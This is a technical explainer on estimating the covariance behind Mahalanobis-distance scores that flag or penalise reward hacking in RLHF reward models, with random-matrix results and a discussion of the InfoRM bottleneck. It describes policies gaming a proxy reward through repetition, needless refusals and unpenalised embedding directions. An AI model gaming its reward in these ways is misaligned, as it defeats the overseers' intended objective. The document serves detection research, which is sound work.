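# Estimating the covariance behind Mahalanobis scores for reward models when preference pairs are few

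## What the score measures, and how many examples preference pairs supply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a judge's mark on the better one. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards.

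*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard reward model. The network maps a prompt x and a response y to an embedding z(x, y), a vector of length d, and a final linear layer with weights θ maps the embedding to the reward, r = θᵀz. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, the pairs constrain θ only along directions in which paired embeddings differ, which matters later for the choice of covariance.

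The reward model predicts the judges' preferences reliably only for responses like those they compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines reward hacking as a policy finding responses that score highly under the proxy reward but fail the intended objective. It treats the problem as a shift in distribution, in which the optimised policy produces responses with lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, had GPT-4 look for three symptoms: heavy repetition, needless refusal and wandering off the question. One remedy is pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Many methods measure that uncertainty by training several reward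 models and comparing their outputs, which takes a lot of computation. The distance of a response's embedding from those of familiar responses is a warning sign that takes less computation, since the reward model already produces the embedding.

### The Mahalanobis score

Take a reference set of n responses, with mean embedding μ and covariance Σ, the d by d matrix of the variances and covariances of the coordinates. The Mahalanobis score of a new embedding z is

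$$s(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Some authors, Miao and colleagues among them, take the square root and call that the distance.

The formula is easier to read along the principal directions of the covariance. These are d perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d, and the reference set has variance λⱼ, an eigenvalue of Σ, along the direction vⱼ. In these terms

$$s(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\left(v_j^\top (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

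Each term is the squared deviation along one direction, divided by the usual variance in that direction. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, equivalently describes the Mahalanobis distance as the straight-line distance after a transformation that removes the correlations and gives every direction a variance of one.

Suppose a two-dimensional reference set has mean zero and a covariance matrix with 2.02 in both diagonal entries and 1.98 in the other two. Its principal directions are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.04. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/0.04 = 50. The second score is much larger because the reference set hardly varies in that direction. The example also suggests that errors in small eigenvalues can change scores more in absolute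 terms. Mistakenly halving the small eigenvalue raises the second score from 50 to 100, while halving the large one raises the first score from 0.5 to 1.

Dividing by variance appeared to help when Miao and colleagues compared three distances on responses to the AlpacaFarm prompts, using a policy built on Llama 2 7B. Mahalanobis distance separated the responses GPT-4 had marked as hacked from the rest. Under Euclidean distance the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for all responses. The comparison covered one model and one dataset, in a latent space the team had trained for the purpose. In the embedding space of a standard reward model, the same team found outliers that did not reliably correspond to hacking.

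A large score is evidence that a response is unusual, but its reward may still be correct, and a response with a small score may have a wrong reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far policies had moved from a reward model's training data, using cosine distance to the average embedding. The policies were trained at several strengths of conservatism with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. More conservative training produced responses closer to the training data, but disagreement among an ensemble of reward models rose. Cosine distance ignores the covariance, so the result does not carry over directly to Mahalanobis scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a small distance means the reward is correct.

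The embedding also limits the score. A score of this kind uses one vector per response, often an average over the response's tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026), which studies the detection of unfamiliar text, gives a toy case in which ordinary and unfamiliar sequences have the same average, so no covariance can separate them.

### Flag and penalty

The score has two uses, and they put different demands on the covariance.

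A response can be flagged as an outlier when its score exceeds a threshold. If the reference embeddings are Gaussian and μ and Σ are known exactly, the score of a fresh ordinary response follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and mean d. Miao and colleagues use this distribution to compute the probability of a score at least as large as the one observed, and flag the response when that probability is below 0.01. In the two-dimensional example the threshold is 9.2, so the rule passes (1, 1) and flags (1, −1). In 128 dimensions, one of the sizes they use for their latent space, the threshold is about 168 and the mean is 128. They report that during reinforcement learning the share of flagged responses stays low at first, then climbs sharply when hacking sets in, early enough to serve as a signal for stopping. The 1% false-alarm rate is only nominal, because they discard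 SFT samples outside a high-probability ellipsoid to bring the reference set closer to a Gaussian.

As a penalty, the score lowers the reward during training:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{s(z(x,y))},$$

where γ sets the strength. Miao and colleagues found γ = 0.1 the best of the values they tried. With GPT-4 as judge, and with their own reward model in both arms, the policy with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% on a set of harmlessness prompts (the rest were ties). On AlpacaFarm it won 28.6% and lost 27.6%, which is close to no difference. The penalty seems to earn its keep where hacking remains to be suppressed.

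A flag with a theoretical threshold needs scores of the right absolute size. If every eigenvalue is estimated at half its true value, all scores double. A typical ordinary response in 128 dimensions then scores 256 instead of 128, and the rule flags nearly everything. The same error only increases the penalty by a factor of √2 for every response, which a smaller γ can offset. Errors that vary by direction affect the penalty more than the flag, because the learning algorithm responds to the penalty at every step. Underestimating an eigenvalue pushes the policy away from harmless changes in that direction, while overestimating it leaves the direction open to exploitation.

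### Which covariance?

Preference data can supply more than one reference set. The simplest choice pools all the responses, chosen and rejected, and ignores the preference labels. Zhang and colleagues build a matrix this way, summing zzᵀ over every response and adding a multiple of the identity to make the matrix invertible. They use it in a confidence bound on the reward. The bound contains the same quadratic form as the Mahalanobis score, but measured from the origin instead of the mean.

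Another matrix is the average of δδᵀ over the pairs, where δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, derives a sum of this form from a Bayesian treatment of the final linear layer, with larger weights on pairs whose two rewards are nearly equal, though its experiments drop the weights to save computation. This matrix can give the opposite result from the pooled matrix of Zhang and colleagues. For example, if a direction encodes the topic of the prompt, both responses in a pair shift along it together, so it cancels in δ and the judges' choices carry no information about the reward weight there. The pooled matrix has a large variance along that direction, which makes the bound small, while the difference matrix has almost none, which makes the uncertainty large. The difference matrix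 follows from the Bradley–Terry formula when the goal is to measure uncertainty about the weights θ, but pooling is the natural choice for checking whether a response resembles those in the data.

The remaining option, which needs no judges, is to sample responses from the SFT model and estimate the mean and covariance from those, as Miao and colleagues do. Since reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, the score then measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Pooled preference responses approximate this only if they came from the same model. Often another model wrote them, and the pooled covariance then describes that model's responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions a common recommendation for that situation, an extra round of fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and its experiments treat the mismatch as a setting to tune.

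### Between prompts and within prompts

The relation between these matrices rests on a standard decomposition. For each prompt x let m(x) be the average embedding over the responses that a model might give to it. Embeddings vary because prompts differ, and also because one prompt admits many responses. The total covariance is the sum of the two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(m(x)\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}.$$

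Pooled responses estimate the total. Now take two responses to the same prompt, and suppose that they are exchangeable in the sense of being independent draws from one distribution of responses to that prompt. Both have average m(x), so m(x) cancels when one subtracts them, and their variances add. Averaged over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = 2\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}.$$

The preference label does not affect this estimate, since swapping chosen and rejected flips the sign of δ and leaves δδᵀ unchanged. Subtracting the mean of δ first, as a routine covariance function would, changes the estimate because it removes the average shift from a rejected to a chosen response. That shift is part of the within-prompt variation, and the part most relevant to a reward model.

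The two responses are not exchangeable when they come from different models, such as a strong one and a weak one. The average of δδᵀ then includes an extra term from the gap between the models' average embeddings, so half that average overstates the within-prompt covariance in the direction of the gap.

Miao and colleagues make a different assumption in the appendix where they connect their penalty to pessimism. They treat the two responses in a pair as independent draws from the overall SFT distribution and conclude that the difference matrix is about twice the SFT covariance. This ignores the shared prompt, which gives the two responses a common topic and makes the covariance between their embeddings equal to the between-prompt covariance. If the between-prompt variance along some direction is 0.9 and the within-prompt variance is 0.1, their approximation gives a variance of 2.0 for the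 differences, but the correct value is 0.2. The argument for pessimism still holds if the within-prompt covariance replaces the total, but it then leads to a different penalty from the one they use.

The size of the within-prompt part depends on the data. *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a study of reward model training, found that the chosen and rejected embeddings of a pair often lie close together, particularly in reasoning tasks, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a few steps. In such data the difference matrix has small eigenvalues, so scores based on it are high. Measuring the deviation from the global mean makes them far too high. In the example above, an ordinary response has an average squared deviation of 1.0 from that mean, so dividing by 0.1 gives 10 along a single direction, where the average should be 1. A within-prompt covariance needs a within-prompt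 centre, such as the average of several SFT responses to the same prompt.

### Counting the examples

Language models of seven or eight billion parameters commonly have a width of d = 4,096. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so at this width it has d(d + 1)/2 = 8,390,656 free entries. If developers have 1,000 preference pairs for a specialised task, those pairs contain 2,000 responses, or 8,192,000 numbers, which is fewer than the covariance has free entries. The mean has only 4,096 entries and needs much less data, and *Pessimism's Paradox* could compute its reference average from a sample no larger than the square root of its training set.

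The shortage is clearer from the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which it has any variance. Two thousand pooled embeddings give a rank of at most 1,999, because subtracting the mean removes one. At least 2,097 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and the Mahalanobis formula requires dividing by them. The difference matrix has a rank of at most 1,000, so at least 3,096 of its eigenvalues are zero. The pooled limit of 1,999 is the sum of at most 999 from the thousand pair midpoints and at most 1,000 from the differences. The limits add because, within each pair, the squared deviations of the two responses from the global mean sum to twice the squared deviation of the midpoint plus half the squared difference, and the same identity holds for whole matrices.

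The pooled matrix needs at least 2,049 pairs to have an inverse and the difference matrix needs 4,096, but an estimate that only just has an inverse is still a bad one. Large public collections have far more pairs than this. *RewardUQ* trains on sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and one family of reward models it builds on was trained on about 26 million. At 62,000 pairs, the dimension ratio (d divided by the number of examples) is about 0.07 for the difference matrix. At 1,000 pairs, it is 4.1 for the difference matrix and nominally 2.05 for the pooled matrix.

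The ratio of 2.05 understates the shortage of data, because 2,000 responses to 1,000 prompts provide less information about the covariance than 2,000 responses to 2,000 prompts. Let ρ be the share of the variance along some direction that lies between prompts, which is also the correlation along that direction between two responses to the same prompt. For Gaussian data, the sampling variance of an estimated variance is 1 + ρ² times what it would be with independent responses, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to 2,000/(1 + ρ²) independent ones. At ρ = 0.9 that is about 1,100, and the effective ratio is about 3.7. The second response adds nothing at ρ = 1, where it repeats the first, and counts in full only at ρ = 0, where the prompt has no effect on the embedding along that direction.

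The number of samples therefore depends on which part of the covariance is being estimated. More responses to the same prompts improve the estimate of only the within-prompt part. Eight SFT responses to each of the 1,000 prompts give 7,000 independent within-prompt contrasts, but there are still only 1,000 prompts. Improving the between-prompt estimate requires new prompts, and the responses to them don't need to be judged. With one SFT response per new prompt, each response counts as a full sample for estimating the total covariance, provided that the prompts resemble those used to train the policy.

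## What goes wrong when dimensions rival examples

With 1,000 preference pairs and a width of 4,096, the sample covariance has no inverse. With just enough pairs for an inverse to exist, that inverse is badly wrong. Results from multivariate statistics describe both failures. Most assume that the reference embeddings are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, the error depends only on n and d, so developers can calculate it before collecting data.

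Below, z̄ is the mean of the n reference embeddings, S is their sample covariance with divisor n − 1, and ŝ(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀS⁻¹(z − z̄) is the estimated score. A held-out response is one not used to compute z̄ or S.

### The spread of sample eigenvalues

Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten observations from a ten-dimensional Gaussian in which every variance is 1 and every correlation is 0, so all ten true eigenvalues equal 1. In a typical sample, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from 0.003 to 3.07. A new observation is independent of the sample, so its average squared deviation along each sample eigenvector is still 1. Its average score is therefore the sum of the reciprocals of the sample eigenvalues, about 386, compared with 10 under the true covariance. The direction with eigenvalue 0.003 contributes 333 of that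 total.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread for large matrices. Let n and d grow together with the dimension ratio c = d/n fixed at 1 or below, and let every true variance be 1. The histogram of sample eigenvalues then approaches the density

$$g(t) = \frac{\sqrt{(b_+ - t)(t - b_-)}}{2\pi c\, t}, \qquad b_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{c})^2,$$

which is zero outside the interval from b₋ to b₊. At c = 0.5 the interval runs from about 0.086 to 2.91. The inverse multiplies a squared deviation by 11.7 at the lower end and by 0.34 at the upper end, so two directions in which ordinary responses vary equally can get weights that differ 34-fold. The range narrows slowly as data accumulate. At c = 0.25 it is still ninefold, and at c = 0.01, with a hundred examples per dimension, the largest weight is about 1.5 times the smallest.

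The same range applies to real embeddings, even though their variances are very unequal. Transforming every embedding so that the true covariance becomes the identity leaves each response's score unchanged, because the sample covariance transforms along with the data. In the new coordinates, the sample eigenvalues are ratios of estimated to true variance, and they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law whatever the original covariance was. At c = 0.5, the sample covariance therefore understates the variance in some directions by a factor of nearly 12 and overstates it in others by a factor of nearly 3.

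With n = 256 and d = 128, the estimated variance along any direction chosen in advance has a standard error of about 9%. The large errors occur in directions that depend on the sample. The 256 examples happen to vary little in some directions, and the inverse of the estimated covariance gives those directions the most weight.

The penalty on the reward has the same errors. Suppose the true variances are all 1 and the policy moves its responses one unit away from the mean. Before scaling by its strength, the square-root penalty should be 1 in every direction, but at c = 0.5 it is about 3.4 along the direction with the smallest sample eigenvalue and 0.59 along the direction with the largest.

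Collecting more data does not fix the problem if the embedding dimension grows at the same rate. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) points out that when n is close to d, the sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors are inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to the true ones as n and d grow. Large variances are affected too. Johnstone gives a formula for the case where one true eigenvalue ℓ is larger than the rest, which all equal 1. If ℓ exceeds 1 + √c, where c = d/n, the top sample eigenvalue settles near ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)), so at c = 0.5 a true variance of 5 appears as about 5.6. If ℓ is below 1 + √c, about 1.71 here, the top sample eigenvalue settles at the same value as if the extra variance were absent.

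### The score of an ordinary held-out response

The effect on the scores of ordinary responses can be calculated exactly. In coordinates where the true covariance is the identity, the deviation z − z̄ of a held-out response is Gaussian with variance 1 + 1/n in each coordinate, where the 1/n comes from error in the estimated mean. The squared length of this deviation is (1 + 1/n) times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom.

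Now rotate the coordinates so that the deviation lies along the first axis. The rotation depends only on the deviation, which is independent of S, and so it leaves the distribution of S unchanged. The score is the squared length multiplied by the first diagonal entry of S⁻¹. That entry is the reciprocal of a residual variance, the variance left in the first coordinate after a linear regression on the other d − 1. The regression spends d − 1 degrees of freedom on its coefficients and one on the mean, leaving n − d of the original n. The first diagonal entry of S⁻¹ is therefore n − 1 divided by a chi-squared variable with n − d degrees of freedom, and

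$$\hat s(z) = \frac{n^2-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\chi^2_d}{\chi^2_{n-d}},$$

with the two chi-squared variables independent. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2), which gives the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat s(z)] = \frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)} \qquad (n > d+2).$$

An F variable is a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, so the exact distribution is

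$$\hat s(z) \sim \frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d)}\,F_{d,\,n-d}.$$

The result goes back to Harold Hotelling's work of 1931. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring manufacturing processes, uses this F distribution to set limits for new measurements, and uses the chi-squared limit only when the true mean and covariance are known. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) gives the equivalent result for the complex-valued data used in signal processing. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) writes the estimated distance between two sample means as the same kind of ratio. When the second sample has only one member, its formula matches the one above except for a different divisor in the covariance. Its numerator also covers responses whose true mean has shifted, so the formula can be used to calculate how many outliers a threshold catches.

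The expected score is roughly d/(1 − d/n), which is close to the correct value of d when n is much larger than d, but double that when d/n is 0.5. For d = 128 again, the chi-squared cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 168. The table gives results for three sizes of reference set and for an exact covariance. For the last column, we assume that some responses come from the same Gaussian with its mean moved by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 60.

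| Reference responses | Mean held-out score | Ordinary responses above 168 | Cut-off that flags 1% | Shifted responses above that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 226 | 95% | 327 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 14% | 197 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 1.4% | 171 | 81% |
| Exact covariance | 128 | 1% | 168 | 81% |

With 300 reference responses, the chi-squared rule flags nearly every ordinary response. Drawing a different 300 would not help, because the average score of ordinary responses has a standard deviation of only about 3 across reference sets, far smaller than the excess of 98.

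Replacing the chi-squared cut-off with one from the F distribution brings the false-alarm rate back to 1% but does not restore the ability to detect outliers, because the errors in S still vary by direction and widen the distribution of ordinary scores. Those scores have a standard deviation of 16 with the exact covariance and about 38 with 300 examples. At the correct cut-off, the share of shifted responses the rule catches falls from 81% to 50%. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured a loss of this kind on language-model embeddings in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*.

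In high dimensions, the chi-squared rule can fail even when the dimension ratio d/n is small. Estimating the covariance raises the mean score by about d²/n, while the chi-squared distribution has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the shift is about d^1.5/(1.41n) standard deviations. At d = 128, the shift reaches one standard deviation when n is about 1,000. At d = 4,096, it does so when n is about 185,000. With d = 4,096 and 62,000 independent responses, the dimension ratio is only 0.07, but the mean held-out score is about 4,386 and the chi-squared cut-off is about 4,310, so more than half of ordinary responses would exceed the cut-off.

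### Scores on the reference set itself

A developer might check a threshold by scoring the reference responses and counting how many exceed it. When d is not far below n, this check gives false reassurance. Adding up the in-sample scores gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\bar z)^\top S^{-1}(z_i-\bar z) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(S^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top\Big) = (n-1)\,d,$$

because the inner sum is (n − 1)S. The average in-sample score is therefore exactly d(n − 1)/n for any data whatever, provided that S has an inverse. At d = 128 and n = 300 it is 127.6, almost the value that theory predicts for a known covariance, while held-out responses average 226.

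The gap arises because each reference response helps determine the mean and covariance used to score it. A response far out in some direction pulls the mean towards itself and raises the estimated variance in that direction, and both effects lower its score. Held-out scores are too high and extreme in-sample scores too low for the same reason, which is that S fits this sample too closely.

*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact distribution of in-sample scores for Gaussian data. The score multiplied by n/(n − 1)² follows a beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2. At d = 128 and n = 300, in-sample scores have a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 16 for the chi-squared distribution. Fewer than one in a thousand reference responses would exceed the cut-off of 168, but 95% of new ordinary responses would.

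In-sample scores also have an upper limit. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, give a short proof that no in-sample score can exceed (n − 1)²/n, whatever the data. With 300 examples the limit is 298, below the correct held-out cut-off of 327, so a developer who used that cut-off to clean the reference set would never remove any response, however strange. The right comparison for reference examples is the beta distribution. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses it to choose how many outliers to remove, so that the in-sample scores of the remaining points match the beta distribution as closely as possible.

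In-sample scores are still useful, because a formula converts each of them into the score that the same response would get if it were left out of the reference set. With ŝᵢ for the in-sample score of response i, the leave-one-out score is

$$\hat s_{(-i)} = \frac{n^2(n-2)\,\hat s_i}{(n-1)\left[(n-1)^2 - n\,\hat s_i\right]}.$$

The formula follows from the algebra of removing one example from the mean and the covariance, and needs no assumption about the distribution. At n = 300, in-sample scores of 128 and 150 become leave-one-out scores of about 225 and 303, so a modest difference in the first can correspond to a large difference in the second. As ŝᵢ approaches the ceiling, the denominator goes to zero and the leave-one-out score grows without limit. Developers can use leave-one-out scores to find out how ordinary unseen responses would score and to choose a threshold, without setting any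 examples aside.

### When dimensions equal or outnumber examples

The ceiling becomes an equality when d reaches n − 1. The sample covariance still has an inverse at that point, but the chi-squared variable in the denominator of the held-out formula has only one degree of freedom, so the expected held-out score is infinite. When d ≥ n, the sample covariance has no inverse. The usual workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives zero weight to every direction whose eigenvalue is zero. Numerical software may apply it without warning.

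Under the pseudoinverse, every reference example gets the same score. Pires and Branco prove this in a few lines. Put the centred reference embeddings in the rows of an n by d matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). Then the matrix

$$X S^{+} X^\top = (n-1)\,X (X^\top X)^{+} X^\top = (n-1)P$$

has the in-sample scores on its diagonal, where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse and P is the projection onto the space that the columns of X span. Each column sums to zero because of the centring, so that space is perpendicular to the vector of ones. Provided that the data contain no exact redundancies, such as duplicated responses, X has rank n − 1, and its columns span everything perpendicular to that vector. It follows that P is the identity matrix minus a matrix with 1/n in every entry. Each diagonal entry of (n − 1)P is therefore (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

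With n = 2,000 pooled responses and d = 4,096, every response scores 1,998, whether it is an exemplary answer or a page of repeated words. The squared distance between any two of them is also constant, at 2(n − 1), so the standardised reference set forms a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. The scores therefore contain no information about the geometry of the original embeddings and cannot be used to rank the reference examples.

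A new response's deviation from the mean splits into a part inside the space that the reference set spans and a part perpendicular to it. The pseudoinverse gives the perpendicular part a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the score. For example, three reference embeddings in three dimensions lie in a plane, and each scores 4/3. A new embedding a thousand units from their mean, perpendicular to that plane, scores zero. With 2,000 reference responses at width 4,096, the score likewise ignores every direction with a zero eigenvalue. If the reward weights have any component along those directions, a policy can raise its reward there without incurring a penalty.

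The part inside the span is unreliable too, and adding examples can make it worse. Suppose every true variance is 1 and n is below d. The non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX match those of the smaller matrix XXᵀ, in which examples and dimensions swap roles, and the average score of an ordinary held-out response is (n − 1)(n² − 1)/(n(d − n)). At d = 4,096 the true average is 4,096. The estimated average is about 323 with 1,000 reference responses, because the score ignores most of the deviation. It rises to about 1,907 with 2,000 responses and about 167,000 with 4,000. Past the point where S becomes invertible, the average falls again, to about 22,700 at n = 5,000, but it approaches the true value only with many more examples. The peak comes from sample eigenvalues that have only just become non-zero. Real embeddings have unequal variances, which would change the figures below n = d, but the danger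 near n = d remains.

Pires and Branco tested five published outlier detectors on data with far more variables than samples. They took gene measurements from 62 tissue samples, 40 of them tumours, with 2,000 variables each. They then simulated 500 Gaussian datasets with the same sizes, means and covariances but no outliers. Each detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so it should have flagged one of the 40 simulated tumour samples on average. Two detectors flagged medians of 12 and 17. The same two had flagged 10 and 21 of the real tumour samples, roughly as many as they flag when there are no outliers. With five variables instead of 2,000, both medians fell to 2.

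Pires and Branco say these two detectors fail because they search for projections in which one point stands apart. Whenever d is at least n − 1, every point has such a projection, one that sends all the other points to the same place. The two detectors that stayed close to their nominal rate at 2,000 variables first reduce the data to a few principal directions.

### Embeddings that are not Gaussian and samples that are not independent

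The in-sample average, the ceiling, the leave-one-out formula and the constant score under the pseudoinverse are algebraic results that hold for any embeddings. The F and beta distributions apply only to Gaussian data. With an exact covariance, the average score of ordinary responses is d under any distribution, but the share above a cut-off can be far from the nominal share.

Suppose that d = 128 and that μ and Σ are exact. Half of the ordinary responses come from a Gaussian with covariance 1.2Σ and half from one with covariance 0.8Σ, perhaps because some kinds of prompt allow more varied answers. The overall covariance is still Σ and the average score is still 128. But about 22% of the more variable half score above 168, the cutoff meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and almost none of the other half do, so the actual rate is about 11%. More reference data does not reduce it, because the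 chi-squared distribution is wrong for this population. Heavy tails also affect the eigenvalues. Johnstone notes that the largest sample eigenvalue behaves radically differently when the entries of the data matrix are heavy-tailed.

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, fitted a Gaussian to features from image classifiers and used Mahalanobis distance to detect anomalies in an industrial inspection dataset. They set a chi-squared threshold for a nominal false-positive rate of 0.3%, but with features from one of the smaller networks it flagged 99.8% of normal images. The covariance estimate already included shrinkage, so the failure is not limited to the plain sample covariance. The experiment does not separate the effect of having few images from that of non-Gaussian features.

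Rippel and colleagues then enlarged the reference sets with altered copies of the same images. This lowered the false-positive rates, at a threshold meant to give 0.3%, to between 5.8% and 44.7%, depending on the network and on which principal components they kept. The copies are not independent samples, so a hundred altered versions of one image supply much less information than a hundred different images. The scores still ranked images well in the same tests, with an AUROC (the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image) between 90% and 97%. A score can therefore rank responses usefully even when its theoretical threshold is unusable.

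The two responses in a preference pair are also dependent, so n pooled responses count as only about n/(1 + ρ²) independent ones, where ρ is again the share of variance between prompts. With 500 pairs, d = 128 and ρ = 0.9 in every direction, the 1,000 responses count as about 550. An ordinary response to a new prompt then scores about 166 on average, and the chi-squared rule flags nearly half of ordinary responses. With 1,000 independent responses, the average would be 147 and the rule would flag 14%.

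Dependence between the two responses to a prompt also biases leave-one-out scores. Removing only one response from the reference set leaves most of the prompt's influence on the mean and covariance, so that response's score is too low. Developers need to remove both responses before scoring either, which takes a slightly longer calculation with the same algebra.

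## Position one: learn a small space and use plentiful unlabelled responses

The errors in the previous section grow with the dimension ratio d/n, and developers can change both d and n. They can raise n by sampling as many responses from the SFT model as their computing resources allow, because estimating a mean and covariance requires embeddings but no preference labels. They can lower d by training the reward model to compress each response into a vector much shorter than the usual 4,096 entries, and measuring distances in that smaller space. Miao and colleagues do both with a reward model they call InfoRM, whose vectors have 128 or 256 entries.

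### Why a small space helps

Estimating the covariance raises the mean score of ordinary responses by about d²/n. Keeping that rise below a tenth of the scores' standard deviation requires about 10,000 independent responses at d = 128 and 29,000 at d = 256, but about 1.9 million at d = 4,096. Ten thousand responses of at most 512 tokens, the limit that Miao and colleagues set during reinforcement learning, total at most about five million tokens. That is a small job for a model with seven billion parameters, if developers have 10,000 different prompts.

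A small space would help even if developers knew the covariance exactly. In 128 dimensions, a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary responses catches 81% of the responses in the earlier example, whose mean has moved by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 60. With the same shift in 4,096 dimensions, a cut-off with the same 1% rate catches only about 5%, because the extra directions add random variation to the score without adding to the shift. The small space has this advantage only if the compression keeps the directions in which exploitative responses differ from ordinary ones.

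Another advantage of fresh SFT responses is that, unlike the preference responses, they were not used to train the reward model. A network that has partly memorised its training pairs may embed them differently from new text, and a covariance computed from them would then describe the wrong distribution.

### How the information bottleneck works

InfoRM's training objective is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that predict a chosen target and penalises any other information they keep. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X be a prompt with its response, S the short vector computed from it (the latent vector), and Y the judge's preference. The objective is

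$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

The first term is the information that the latent vector carries about the preference. The second is the information it carries about the text beyond what the preference explains, and β is the weight of the penalty on that second term.

Nobody can compute these terms directly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound. An encoder, made up of a language model and one extra linear layer, gives each response a centre aⱼ and a noise level τⱼ in every latent dimension j. The network then draws Sⱼ = aⱼ + τⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise, and a small decoder network turns S into the reward r. The noise limits how much S can carry, since the decoder can tell two responses apart only if their centres are far apart relative to the noise. For a pair with chosen response w and rejected response l, training maximises

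$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\,[K_w + K_l], \qquad K = \tfrac12\sum_j \left(a_j^2 + \tau_j^2 - 1 - \ln \tau_j^2\right),$$

where K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the encoder's Gaussian for that response and a standard Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance.

A dimension with centre 0 and noise level 1 for every response carries no information and has no KL penalty. A dimension that places responses at +1 or −1 with a noise level of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 per response, or 0.16 per pair at β = 0.1. It improves the training objective only if it raises the average log-likelihood of a pair by more than 0.16. For comparison, that log-likelihood is −0.69 when the model is guessing. Dimensions that encode features judges ignore should therefore collapse to centre 0 and noise level 1.

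This compression seems to lose little accuracy. Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM and a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference datasets, starting from each of four language models. On test pairs from the same datasets, InfoRM's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 2.4 points higher than the standard model's. On four benchmarks from other sources, it was always higher, by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

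### What the bottleneck does to the covariance

The cost K also affects the distribution of latent vectors across responses. Averaged over the training data, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = I(X;S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where p(S) is the distribution of latent vectors over all responses. The second term pulls that distribution towards a standard Gaussian. If the pull succeeded completely, and held for SFT responses too, their covariance would be the identity. Developers would then have nothing to estimate, and Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would agree.

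In the one comparison that Miao and colleagues report, only Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from the rest, so the SFT covariance in that latent space must be far from the identity. This may be partly because a β of 0.1 only weakly pulls the covariance toward the identity, and partly because the encoder was trained on Anthropic's preference data while the reference responses came from a model fine-tuned on different conversations. Even in 128 dimensions, then, the score depends on a good estimate of the covariance.

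The encoder's noise can help with that estimate. The covariance of the sampled vectors is the covariance of the centres plus a diagonal matrix of the average τⱼ² in each dimension. In a large reference set, no eigenvalue can fall much below the smallest average. The noise thus acts as a ridge term (a constant added to the eigenvalues before inverting), except that training sets its size separately in each dimension. This works only if the scoring code samples the noise. The formulas for the score include the noise, but the published pseudocode does not show whether the code samples it.

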